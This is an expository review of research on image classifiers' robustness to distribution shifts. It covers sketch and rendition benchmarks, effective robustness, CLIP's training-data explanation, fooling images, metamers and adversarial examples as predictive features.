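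AlexNet had been trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs before the PACS experiments, so photographs were not a new style for it. Its high score on them is therefore not evidence that networks generalise better from drawings to photographs than from photographs to drawings.

### Sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes

A test with only seven classes, as different as guitar and giraffe, is easy. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, accepted only black-and-white results, and deleted irrelevant pictures by hand. When fewer than 50 pictures of a class remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

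AlexNet's top answer was right for 12.0% of the sketches, and its top five answers included the right class for 24.8%. Its top answer is right for about 57% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of this drop may be unavoidable, because a black-and-white sketch may not contain enough detail to tell one breed of terrier from another. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately people classify the sketches, so it is unclear how much of the drop is avoidable.

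The gain from their training method depended heavily on the test. They attached small classifiers to an early layer of AlexNet, each of which predicted the object from a single location. They then trained the main network to make these classifiers fail while still classifying the image correctly itself. The aim was to make the network rely more on the object's overall structure. On PACS, which has seven classes, the method raised accuracy on sketches from 54% to 63%, but on ImageNet-Sketch, which has a thousand, it raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.1%.

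ImageNet-R (for "renditions") covers more styles and fewer classes. ImageNet's makers had told their workers to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Hendrycks and colleagues instead looked for renditions, mainly on Flickr, by searching for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid workers selected the correct pictures and graduate students checked them, which left 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet classes. The team chose classes that had many renditions and where mistakes would be obvious, so telling similar terriers apart matters less here than in ImageNet-Sketch.

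ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, excluding the mirrored copies and some faulty images, so the two test sets are not independent. Some renditions are three-dimensional objects. A photograph of a plush dog has ordinary light and shadow, but the material and often the proportions differ from those of a real dog.

The table compares accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes:

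| Network | Photographs | Renditions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on 14 million photographs | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |

AugMix combines simple alterations of the training photographs. DeepAugment produces stranger ones by passing each photograph through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights and internal signals. Using both raised accuracy on renditions by almost 11 points, with practically no loss on photographs. Training on ten times as many labelled images raised accuracy on renditions by only about one point.

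The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap in the table, but it is the least accurate on both kinds of picture. Its gap is small mainly because it does so much worse than the others on photographs. A fair measure of robustness therefore has to include accuracy on photographs.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed such a measure, called effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy that its ordinary score would lead us to expect:

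effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

The function β comes from many standard models without any special protection. Researchers plot each model's ordinary accuracy against its shifted accuracy and fit a straight line. Before fitting, they convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This stretches the top of the scale, where each further point is harder to gain. The line has the form

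logit(shifted accuracy) = a × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b

Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = −1.10. Since e^−1.10 is about one third, the shift divides the odds of a correct answer by about three. A standard model with 90% ordinary accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so its odds on the shifted test should be about 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. A standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which should become about 4 to 3, or 57% accuracy.

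Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, which we can now compare using this line:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 57% | +18 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 75% | +1 point |

Model B is slightly more accurate than Model A on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures explains nearly all of that. Model A does far better on the shifted pictures than other models with the same accuracy on ordinary ones.

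A user choosing between the two for shifted pictures should still pick B. A heavily protected model could also have high effective robustness but be bad at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare each protected model with its unprotected version, and consider a protection useful only if it improves both measures.

### How closely models follow the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. A model's accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in nearly the same way. The prediction was also close for ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects at odd angles. Most techniques meant to increase robustness, including many that worked well against artificial noise or blur, gave little or no improvement beyond this prediction when the changes were natural. Only training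 on much larger and more varied collections helped across several natural changes, and it did not always work. One network trained on 300 million images was no more robust than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

The effects were larger on renditions. The best models with extra training data, Noisy Student and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored up to 29.1 points above the line on ImageNet-R. Noisy Student also did well on unusual poses. DeepAugment with AugMix reached 11.2 points without extra data, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7.

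Hendrycks and colleagues take the success of DeepAugment as clear evidence that such techniques can help with natural changes. The results from Taori and colleagues support them on renditions, but DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that no alteration of the training pictures helped much when networks trained on North American shop fronts were tested on French ones. The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Altering the surfaces of training pictures seems to help when the test pictures differ in their surfaces, and much less when they differ in other ways.

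Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined how general these straight lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and tested them on tasks that included satellite images and camera-trap photographs. For ImageNetV2, a line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, changing a network's size or training it for longer or on more pictures from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

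For some changes, a network's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the changed ones. Among networks that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in tissue images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The relationship was also weak for ordinary random noise on small pictures, where a straight line explained only 44% of the variation.

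### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical case in which a line must appear. Suppose each picture is a list of d numbers. The pictures of one class form a round cloud centred on the point μ, and those of the other class form a cloud of the same spread σ centred on −μ. A classifier with weights w adds up the weighted numbers and checks whether the total is positive. Its accuracy is

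accuracy = Φ( w·μ / (σ|w|) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Now let the test pictures change. The centre moves from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction and β is now just a number, and the spread becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) (w·Δ / |w|)

The last term depends on how closely the random direction Δ lines up with the classifier's weights. In thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so this term is close to zero. The remaining terms give the same straight line for every classifier, however it was trained. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, an accuracy of 84.1% becomes 75.8%, and 97.7% becomes 91.9%.

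The argument holds only if the weights w are unrelated to the change Δ. If the training data contain information about the change, the weights can align with it, and the classifier can end up above the line. Photographs don't form round clouds of data points, so this is an illustration, not a theory of vision. But it suggests that models trained on the web might do unusually well on drawings because the web contains so many of them.

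### CLIP rises above the line

CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, departed furthest from the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, tested it "zero-shot", meaning without training it on any labelled ImageNet pictures. The tests used seven datasets with natural changes, including ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. On average across these datasets, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) found that BASIC, a later family of models, continued the trend.

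OpenAI's researchers then fitted a new last layer to CLIP's features, using the ImageNet training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, and it also rose on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. But it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. The earlier layers did not change, so the features that had worked for drawings were still there, but the new last layer weighted them to best suit photographs.

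Nearly all the benefit over ordinary ImageNet models disappeared in this experiment. That result may depend on how the last layer was fitted. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that further training on ImageNet lowered the effective robustness of a range of CLIP-like models, but a significant part remained.

### Testing five explanations for CLIP's robustness

CLIP differs from a standard classifier in many ways, and OpenAI's experiments could not show which difference made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, training with captions, testing with written class descriptions, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching related pairs.

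The number of training images was the easiest explanation to rule out. The earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the same collection lowers accuracy but keeps the model on the same line relating accuracy on standard test images to accuracy on images from a shifted distribution.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They used CLIP's method to train one ResNet-50 on these pictures and captions, and trained another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with the language network from OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

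They also tried the reverse, keeping web images but removing most of the language. They used about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from a collection called YFCC, on which CLIP training does produce some robustness. A vision transformer first trained on the pictures alone with SimCLR, the label-free method mentioned in connection with noise. The team then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 1.7 million pictures, and trained the transformer as an ordinary classifier on these. The table compares it with a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions:

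| Training on YFCC | ImageNet | Average on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then ordinary classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The classifier had no language network, yet its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

The remaining two possible causes did not explain the effect either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of the written class descriptions. Some raised effective robustness slightly, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses did the same. Several networks trained on ImageNet pictures with contrastive or similar methods showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images are the main cause, and that captions help only indirectly, by allowing training on varied web images that nobody has labelled.

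The evidence that captions are unnecessary is strong because the models being compared trained on the same pictures, but those models had low accuracy. The caption-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs and 2.7% of ImageNet-Sketch images, while the best CLIP model reached about 76% on ImageNet without any ImageNet training. Captions might matter more at a larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls it an open question which of CLIP's differences from other models makes it robust.

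The result of Fang and colleagues also appears to conflict with that of Taori and colleagues, who found that several networks trained on YFCC had almost no effective robustness on renditions. A likely explanation is that nearly all the models in Taori and colleagues' collection had trained on ImageNet at some stage, often last, whereas Fang and colleagues' classifier took its labels from YFCC itself. If further training on ImageNet removes much of the benefit, as it did with CLIP, the two results are compatible.

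Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to the greater diversity of web images, but their comparison does not isolate diversity because YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways. One difference may be the presence of drawings, paintings and toys.

### New styles or familiar ones

If CLIP's advantage on drawings comes from its training images, it may not be generalising to a new style at all. A sketch that is out of distribution for an ImageNet-trained network may be quite ordinary for a model trained on the web. Taori and colleagues had already raised this concern about the models trained on Instagram images, and had asked the makers of that collection how many renditions it contained.

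Mayilvahanan and colleagues investigated this in two studies with seemingly contradictory results. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed web images from the training data if they were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images lost no significant accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet-trained models with comparable performance. CLIP therefore does not depend on having seen near copies of the test pictures.

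*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted images from LAION, a public collection of web images, by style. This produced clean training sets of only natural images or only renditions, as well as mixtures of the two. When CLIP was trained on only one of the two kinds, its ability to generalise fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. The smaller training set probably does not fully explain the drop, because shrinking a collection at random does not usually change how a model's accuracy on shifted images relates to its accuracy on standard ones.

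The studies give different answers because they remove different training images. For a test sketch of a zebra, the closest picture in ImageNet is probably a photograph, so the 2023 method removes web drawings that resemble the sketch more closely than that photograph does. It can keep an ink drawing of a dancer, which may not be close to any test picture, but the 2024 method removes that drawing too. A model trained on what the 2023 method keeps could learn from thousands of such drawings how lines represent the edges of solid objects, and then combine this with what it has learned about zebras from photographs.

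| Training images | Close matches to test drawings | Other drawings | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web collection | included | included | high |
| Close matches removed | removed | many probably remain | almost as high |
| Natural images only | removed | removed | about as low as after ImageNet training |

On this reading, CLIP can recognise a familiar kind of object in a familiar style even if it has never seen a similar picture of that object in that style, so it is generalising rather than just remembering particular images. But there is little evidence that CLIP can recognise objects in a style that is missing from its training data, whereas people apparently can recognise them in a kind of drawing they have never seen before. A more direct test of this explanation would keep drawings in the training set but remove every drawing of the tested classes. If the explanation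 is right, the model should still recognise most of those classes in drawings.

### What the older test sets still measure

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch still separate models trained only on photographs from models trained on web images. They are much less useful for deciding which of two web-trained models generalises better to new styles, because the one with the higher score may have trained on more drawings. The test pictures also came from Google Images and Flickr, so a large web training set may contain some of them. PACS has the same weakness, because even if sketches are left out of the last stage of training, the network may have seen them earlier among millions of web images.

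According to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, research on transfer between styles mostly stopped once web-trained models did very well on these test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that the problem remains unsolved, and they released their sorted training sets and models. When models are trained on a set without renditions, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch again measure transfer to unseen styles, as their makers intended.

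Two newer tests, the line drawings of Kim and colleagues and the painted anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, also still distinguish between models. But they were designed to measure how much models use shape, and neither controls which styles the models had already seen.

None of these style-filtering experiments included the conversational models of 2025 and 2026. A high score from such a model on ImageNet-Sketch would show that it can recognize objects in sketches, which may be all a user needs. To show that it can handle an unfamiliar style, researchers would have to know what was in its training data or commission drawings in a style newer than that data.

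## Generalisation in directions people did not intend

Many networks fail to recognise a bus lying on its side, although people still can. Networks also give the same label to pictures that no person would group together. In their 2020 article on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues explain both differences in the same way. Networks that fail on changed pictures have still learned something that they apply to new pictures, so the article describes the problem as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". In one example, standard networks confidently label an abstract pattern "guitar". They may have learned to detect curves or strings, which identify guitars in photographs but also occur in other pictures. The Gradient's popular account makes a stronger claim, that networks "generalize perfectly well albeit in directions that hardly make sense to humans".

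### An answer survives when its cues survive

A decision rule uses only part of the information in a picture. Write c(x) for the cues that a network uses in picture x, and g for the step that turns those cues into a class name:

answer = g(c(x))

A network's answer depends only on c(x), the cues it uses from an image x. The answer stays the same if a change to the image leaves those cues intact, even when the image looks very different to a person, but it may change if the cues do, even when a person sees no difference. The network can therefore classify a new kind of image reliably only if those cues are still present.

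Removing a cue is certain to change a network's answer only if the network relies on that cue alone. A network that can use either of two cues gives the same answer when one of them is missing.

The table shows what three single-cue rules predict. The first is roughly how people classify objects, and researchers have attributed the other two to networks.

| Change | Overall shape (people) | Texture and small parts (networks) | Background (networks) |
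|---|---|---|---|
| Object's texture swapped, outline kept | same answer | answer changes | same answer |
| Object's parts scrambled | answer lost | same answer | same answer |
| Background replaced | same answer | same answer | answer changes |

Measured results match this table only roughly. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin by its texture, but misleading backgrounds usually don't determine networks' answers, though they do influence them. People don't strictly match the first column either, since they still recognise many photographs whose parts have been shuffled.

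### Two kinds of mismatch

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define two ways a network can differ from a reliable observer, such as a person. Let D(x) be the network's answer and o(x) the observer's. Suppose they agree on picture x, and someone then changes it to x*.

- The network is too sensitive if o(x*) = o(x) but D(x*) ≠ D(x). People ignore the change and the network does not.
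- The network is too invariant if D(x*) = D(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x). The network ignores the change and people do not.

Mild noise and one-pixel shifts expose excessive sensitivity. Excessive invariance is harder to notice, because the network's output stays the same when it should change.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same picture can illustrate both faults, depending on which original it is compared with. The cat with elephant skin shows that ResNet-50 is too sensitive to skin when compared with an ordinary photograph of a cat, and that it does not respond to the loss of the elephant's shape when compared with a photograph of an elephant. A rule that uses the wrong cue in place of the right one will normally have both faults.

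Researchers look for excessive invariance by generating images that keep the network's response fixed, or push it towards a chosen class, and examining the results.

### Patterns that networks label with near certainty

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated pictures with an algorithm modelled on evolution. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the program stored the picture that AlexNet had so far given the highest probability for that class. It repeatedly picked one of these pictures at random, altered it slightly and ran AlexNet on the result. If the altered picture got a higher probability for any class than that class's stored picture, it replaced the stored one.

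The program stored pictures in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel had its own colour values, which changed independently, so the pictures looked like television static. In the indirect version, a small formula calculated each pixel's colour from its position. One change to the formula altered the whole picture, so the pictures tended to have symmetrical or repeating patterns.

After 5,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence on the patterned pictures was 88.11%, similar to its confidence on real photographs. Its median confidence on the static pictures was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. Some did resemble their class, but people would not have named most of them without the label.

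AlexNet can be this confident partly because softmax uses only the differences between the class scores. Suppose a classifier with three classes scores a strange pattern −8 for cat, −2 for chicken and −9 for dog. The probability of chicken is then 99.7%, even if all three scores are far lower than those of ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar explanation. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that contains real examples. A model that also estimated how common each kind of picture is could discount strange ones, but in 2014 such models could not yet handle ImageNet pictures.

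The patterns do, however, share features with the objects the network labels them as. The "baseball" picture has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange on the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many pictures repeat one element, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the network depends more on small and medium-sized features than on an object's overall structure, since a real object rarely has so many copies of one part. A network that adds up votes from small patches, as a BagNet does, would produce the same effect.

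Other networks responded to some of the same patterns. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the pictures evolved using either one. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreement was 17 to 21%. Chance agreement would be close to 0.1%, so the networks had learned some of the same cues, but most of the pictures exploited something more specific to one design.

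Nguyen and colleagues also tried to correct the fault by retraining AlexNet with an extra class for fooling images. The network's median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the "fooling" class. It had apparently learned to detect what such formulas produce rather than what makes a picture unrecognisable. The same remedy failed on a network that classifies handwritten digits, even after 15 repetitions.

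### Different pictures with identical scores

A classifier gives a fooling image the same label as real photographs, but the class scores may differ. Jacobsen and colleagues, however, built images whose 1,000 class scores were all identical to those of a photograph of something else.

They used a network that loses no information before its final step. It turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, reads the first 1,000 as the class scores and ignores the rest. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the list would hold 150,528 numbers, so more than 99% of them would have no influence on the answer. The network can also run backwards and turn such a list into a picture. This makes the test simple:

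1. Run picture A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep all the other numbers.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards.

The resulting picture looks like B in the published examples, but the network gives it exactly the same scores as A. If A is a dog and B is a truck, the picture would look like a truck but get the same probabilities as the dog.

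This network classified ImageNet images about as well as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, by adjusting the pixels of pictures until the network's scores approximately matched those for another image.

Some pictures must get the same scores, because the classifier reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000. An ideal classifier would also give many pictures the same scores, but only if they showed the same kind of object. The important finding is that the pictures sharing scores here show different kinds of object. The evidence is how the combined pictures look, because the study did not measure how people would label them.

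The ignored numbers still contained the missing information about shape, at least for handwritten digits. A second classifier trained only on those numbers did better than the original. The original network's scores depended on too little of the information it had kept.

Jacobsen and colleagues then gave networks an easier cue than the digit. In one training set, a single pixel at the left edge revealed the digit by its position. In another, every digit had its own kind of background texture. In testing, they removed the pixel or paired digits and textures at random. The table gives the error rates:

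| Network | Pixel present | Pixel removed | Matching texture | Random texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0% | 73.8% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network | 0% | 57.1% | 0.2% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, modified loss | 0.02% | 34.7% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Guessing among ten digits gives a 90% error rate, so the ResNet with random textures had learned almost nothing about the digits. The modified loss penalises the network for leaving information about the class in the ignored numbers. The paper's reported improvement of up to 38 points compares the invertible network with the ResNet. For the same network, the modified loss lowered the error rate by 22 and 14 points, which is useful but far from solving the problem.

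### Matching a network layer by layer

When a network gives two different pictures identical class scores, the scores alone do not show where in the network the difference disappears. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) investigated this question using model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer is a picture that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same responses in a chosen layer of a network.

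The method starts with random noise and changes the pixels until the network's responses match its responses to a photograph. Unlike texture synthesis, it matches the responses position by position. If two pictures produce the same responses in one layer, they also produce the same responses in all later layers. Feather and colleagues accepted the resulting picture, called a metamer, only if its responses matched the photograph's far more closely than the responses to random pictures match each other, and the network gave it the same class as the photograph.

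People then sorted metamers and ordinary photographs into the 16 everyday categories. If a network discarded only information that people don't need for recognition, people would recognise its metamers from every layer. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, but people's accuracy fell for later layers. Many metamers from the final layers looked like noise, and accuracy there was near the 6.25% expected from guessing. This happened with all five networks trained on ImageNet and with five others trained on larger collections.

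Networks trained without labels gave much the same result. Training on repainted photographs, which raises shape bias, did not help either. A network can therefore tend to classify cue-conflict images by shape rather than texture and still fail to use much of the information that people need.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it, made the metamers more recognisable, although never as recognisable as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not. Resistance to attack apparently does not explain the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks it did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers. A version of AlexNet with extra blurring before subsampling also had more recognisable metamers than another version that was equally resistant to attack.

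*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. This seems to conflict with the metamer result, but the two studies test different changes. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore every change below a certain size, including some that alter the class, such as a short stroke that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. The metamer test sets no limit on how far a picture may differ from the original. Training could plausibly make a network less invariant to large changes and more invariant to small ones that alter the class.

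Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognised a network's metamers closely followed how well other networks recognised them. Metamers that people could not recognise tended to be unrecognisable to the other networks too. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, which also complicates the idea that networks generalise in one direction and people in another.

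Metamers and fooling images show that a network can assign a picture to a class that people would reject. Because a search program made these pictures for a particular network, they don't show how often such pictures would occur in use. None of these experiments tested conversational models.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The evidence so far shows that networks follow cues that people do not recognise, but not whether those cues carry real information about the objects. Adversarial examples provide a way to test this. They are pictures with changes too small for people to notice, calculated from a network's weights to change its answer. Some researchers had regarded them as accidents caused by the huge number of possible pictures or by chance patterns in the training set. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*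 that the changes alter patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on normal pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class. A picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. Change the picture very slightly, so that the network labels it as the target class.
4. Replace the original label with the target. The picture still looks like a dog to people, but its label is now "cat".
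5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, then test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

The third step finds the best picture within a small distance ε of the original x:

x′ = the picture with the lowest loss for class t, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here t is the target class, and ‖x′ − x‖ measures the total change in the pixels.

In one version, the target was random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "ship". The table gives the new network's accuracy on normal test pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and from Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer and broader classes than the full set:

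| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network learned to label most normal pictures correctly, even though a person would see no connection between the pictures and the labels in the random version. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The normal pictures contain none of the added changes, so the network can succeed only if patterns like those added to the dog also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. Training on meaningless noise that happened to cause errors in the first network would not have helped with real cats.

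The fixed version is the harder test because the visible object in each training picture perfectly predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would label every dog in the test set "cat" and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, which shows that it learned the faint patterns even though an obvious, fully reliable cue was available.

### Why a useful pattern can be fragile

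Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the class, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change. For two classes, let y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let f(x) be the feature's value in picture x. Then

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) > 0, over all permitted changes δ

They also analyse a simple mathematical case, in which the pictures of each class form a cloud of points that is wider in some directions than in others. An invented example with two measurements shows what happens. Measurement A averages +10 for dogs and −10 for cats, with a typical spread of 5. Measurement B averages only +1 and −1, but its spread is just 0.25. If the measurements vary independently in bell curves, A alone would be right 97.7% of the time and B alone more than 99.99%. The best combination divides each average by the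 square of its spread:

score = 0.4A + 16B

The classifier outputs "dog" when the score is positive. An average dog scores 4 + 16 = 20. Suppose an attacker may move the measurements by a total distance of 2. Lowering A from 10 to 8 leaves the score at 19.2. Lowering B from 1 to −1 reduces it to 4 − 16 = −12, so the output becomes "cat". Both measurements are useful, but only A is robust.

Ordinary training puts most of the weight on B because B separates the classes better. Adversarial training moves weight towards A, which makes the classifier more robust to attack but can make it less accurate on normal examples. Ilyas and colleagues note that this conflict is not inevitable, since they also constructed a case in which a classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

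They also tested the idea by trying to remove the fragile patterns from the training set. As in the metamer experiment, they changed randomly chosen pictures until a network's last-layer responses matched its responses to a given training picture. When they used an adversarially trained network for the matching, a second network trained normally on the new pictures had good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used a standard network, the second network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The pictures made with the standard network looked more like the random starting pictures than the training pictures they matched, which is independent evidence of excessive invariance.

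If different networks learn the same fragile patterns, a change that fools one should often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned best from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Bugs, leaks and artefacts

One possible objection is that the small changes might contain traces of the target class that people could see if the changes were stronger. In a reply cited by Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in the random version and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage explains the fixed version less easily, because its robust features point to the wrong class overall.

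In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but do not transfer to others and cannot teach a new network to classify normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that predictive patterns are one source of adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights without using patterns in the data. The broader explanation is still in use, and *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster adversarial training, attributes vulnerability mainly to predictive but fragile features.

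The 63.3% accuracy shows that the faint patterns are enough to classify many small pictures, but it does not measure how much a normally trained network depends on them. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the experiment shows only that the patterns are predictive within that collection, which is also true of the hospital token in the X-ray scans. A pattern produced by a camera or by image compression could be predictive within the collection and still be a shortcut.

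### Can people guess the network's answer?

People can often tell which label a network gave a fooling image, which suggests that the ways networks generalise make some sense to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed participants 48 of the patterned pictures bred by Nguyen and colleagues. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture, and asked them to choose between its label and one drawn at random from the other pictures. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 pictures.

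Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder by offering all 48 labels, and 88% of participants matched the machine more often than expected by chance. When a separate group labelled the pictures themselves, with no mention of a machine, the figure was 90%. Participants also did better than chance with the static pictures, with altered digits and with photographs that had a small patch of noise in one corner.

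Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected that these percentages say little about how often people and networks agree. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a guesser will match the machine once on average. A participant who matched it twice counted as agreeing, and so did half of those who matched it once. A blindfolded person has a 26% chance of at least two matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so by this measure

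26% + ½ × 37% ≈ 45%

of blindfolded people would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of answers that matched instead:

| Task | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of 48 labels, naming the picture | 10.0% | 2.1% |
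| Matching a label to one of eight static pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit, nine options | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a patch of noise | 73.5% | 50% |
| Solid object with an altered surface | 59.6% | 50% |

All the averages were above chance, but none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half the pictures. Agreement also varied widely from picture to picture. The "chain-link fence" picture looks like a chain-link fence, but agreement on 21 of the 48 pictures was at or below chance.

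Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were mostly eliminating labels with the wrong colour or outline, so they chose ten of the pictures and offered labels that fitted the same superficial features. For example, the network labels a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer when choosing among all 1,000 labels. In another experiment, they replaced pictures with others bred for the same classes, and agreement fell from well above chance to below it.

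The researchers used their own judgement to choose difficult competing labels, so 28.5% is not a typical level of agreement. It does show that much of the earlier agreement depended on easy alternatives. The two teams' results are compatible because people can often see why a network might have chosen a label, even though they find the features behind its high-confidence classification only weak evidence for that label.

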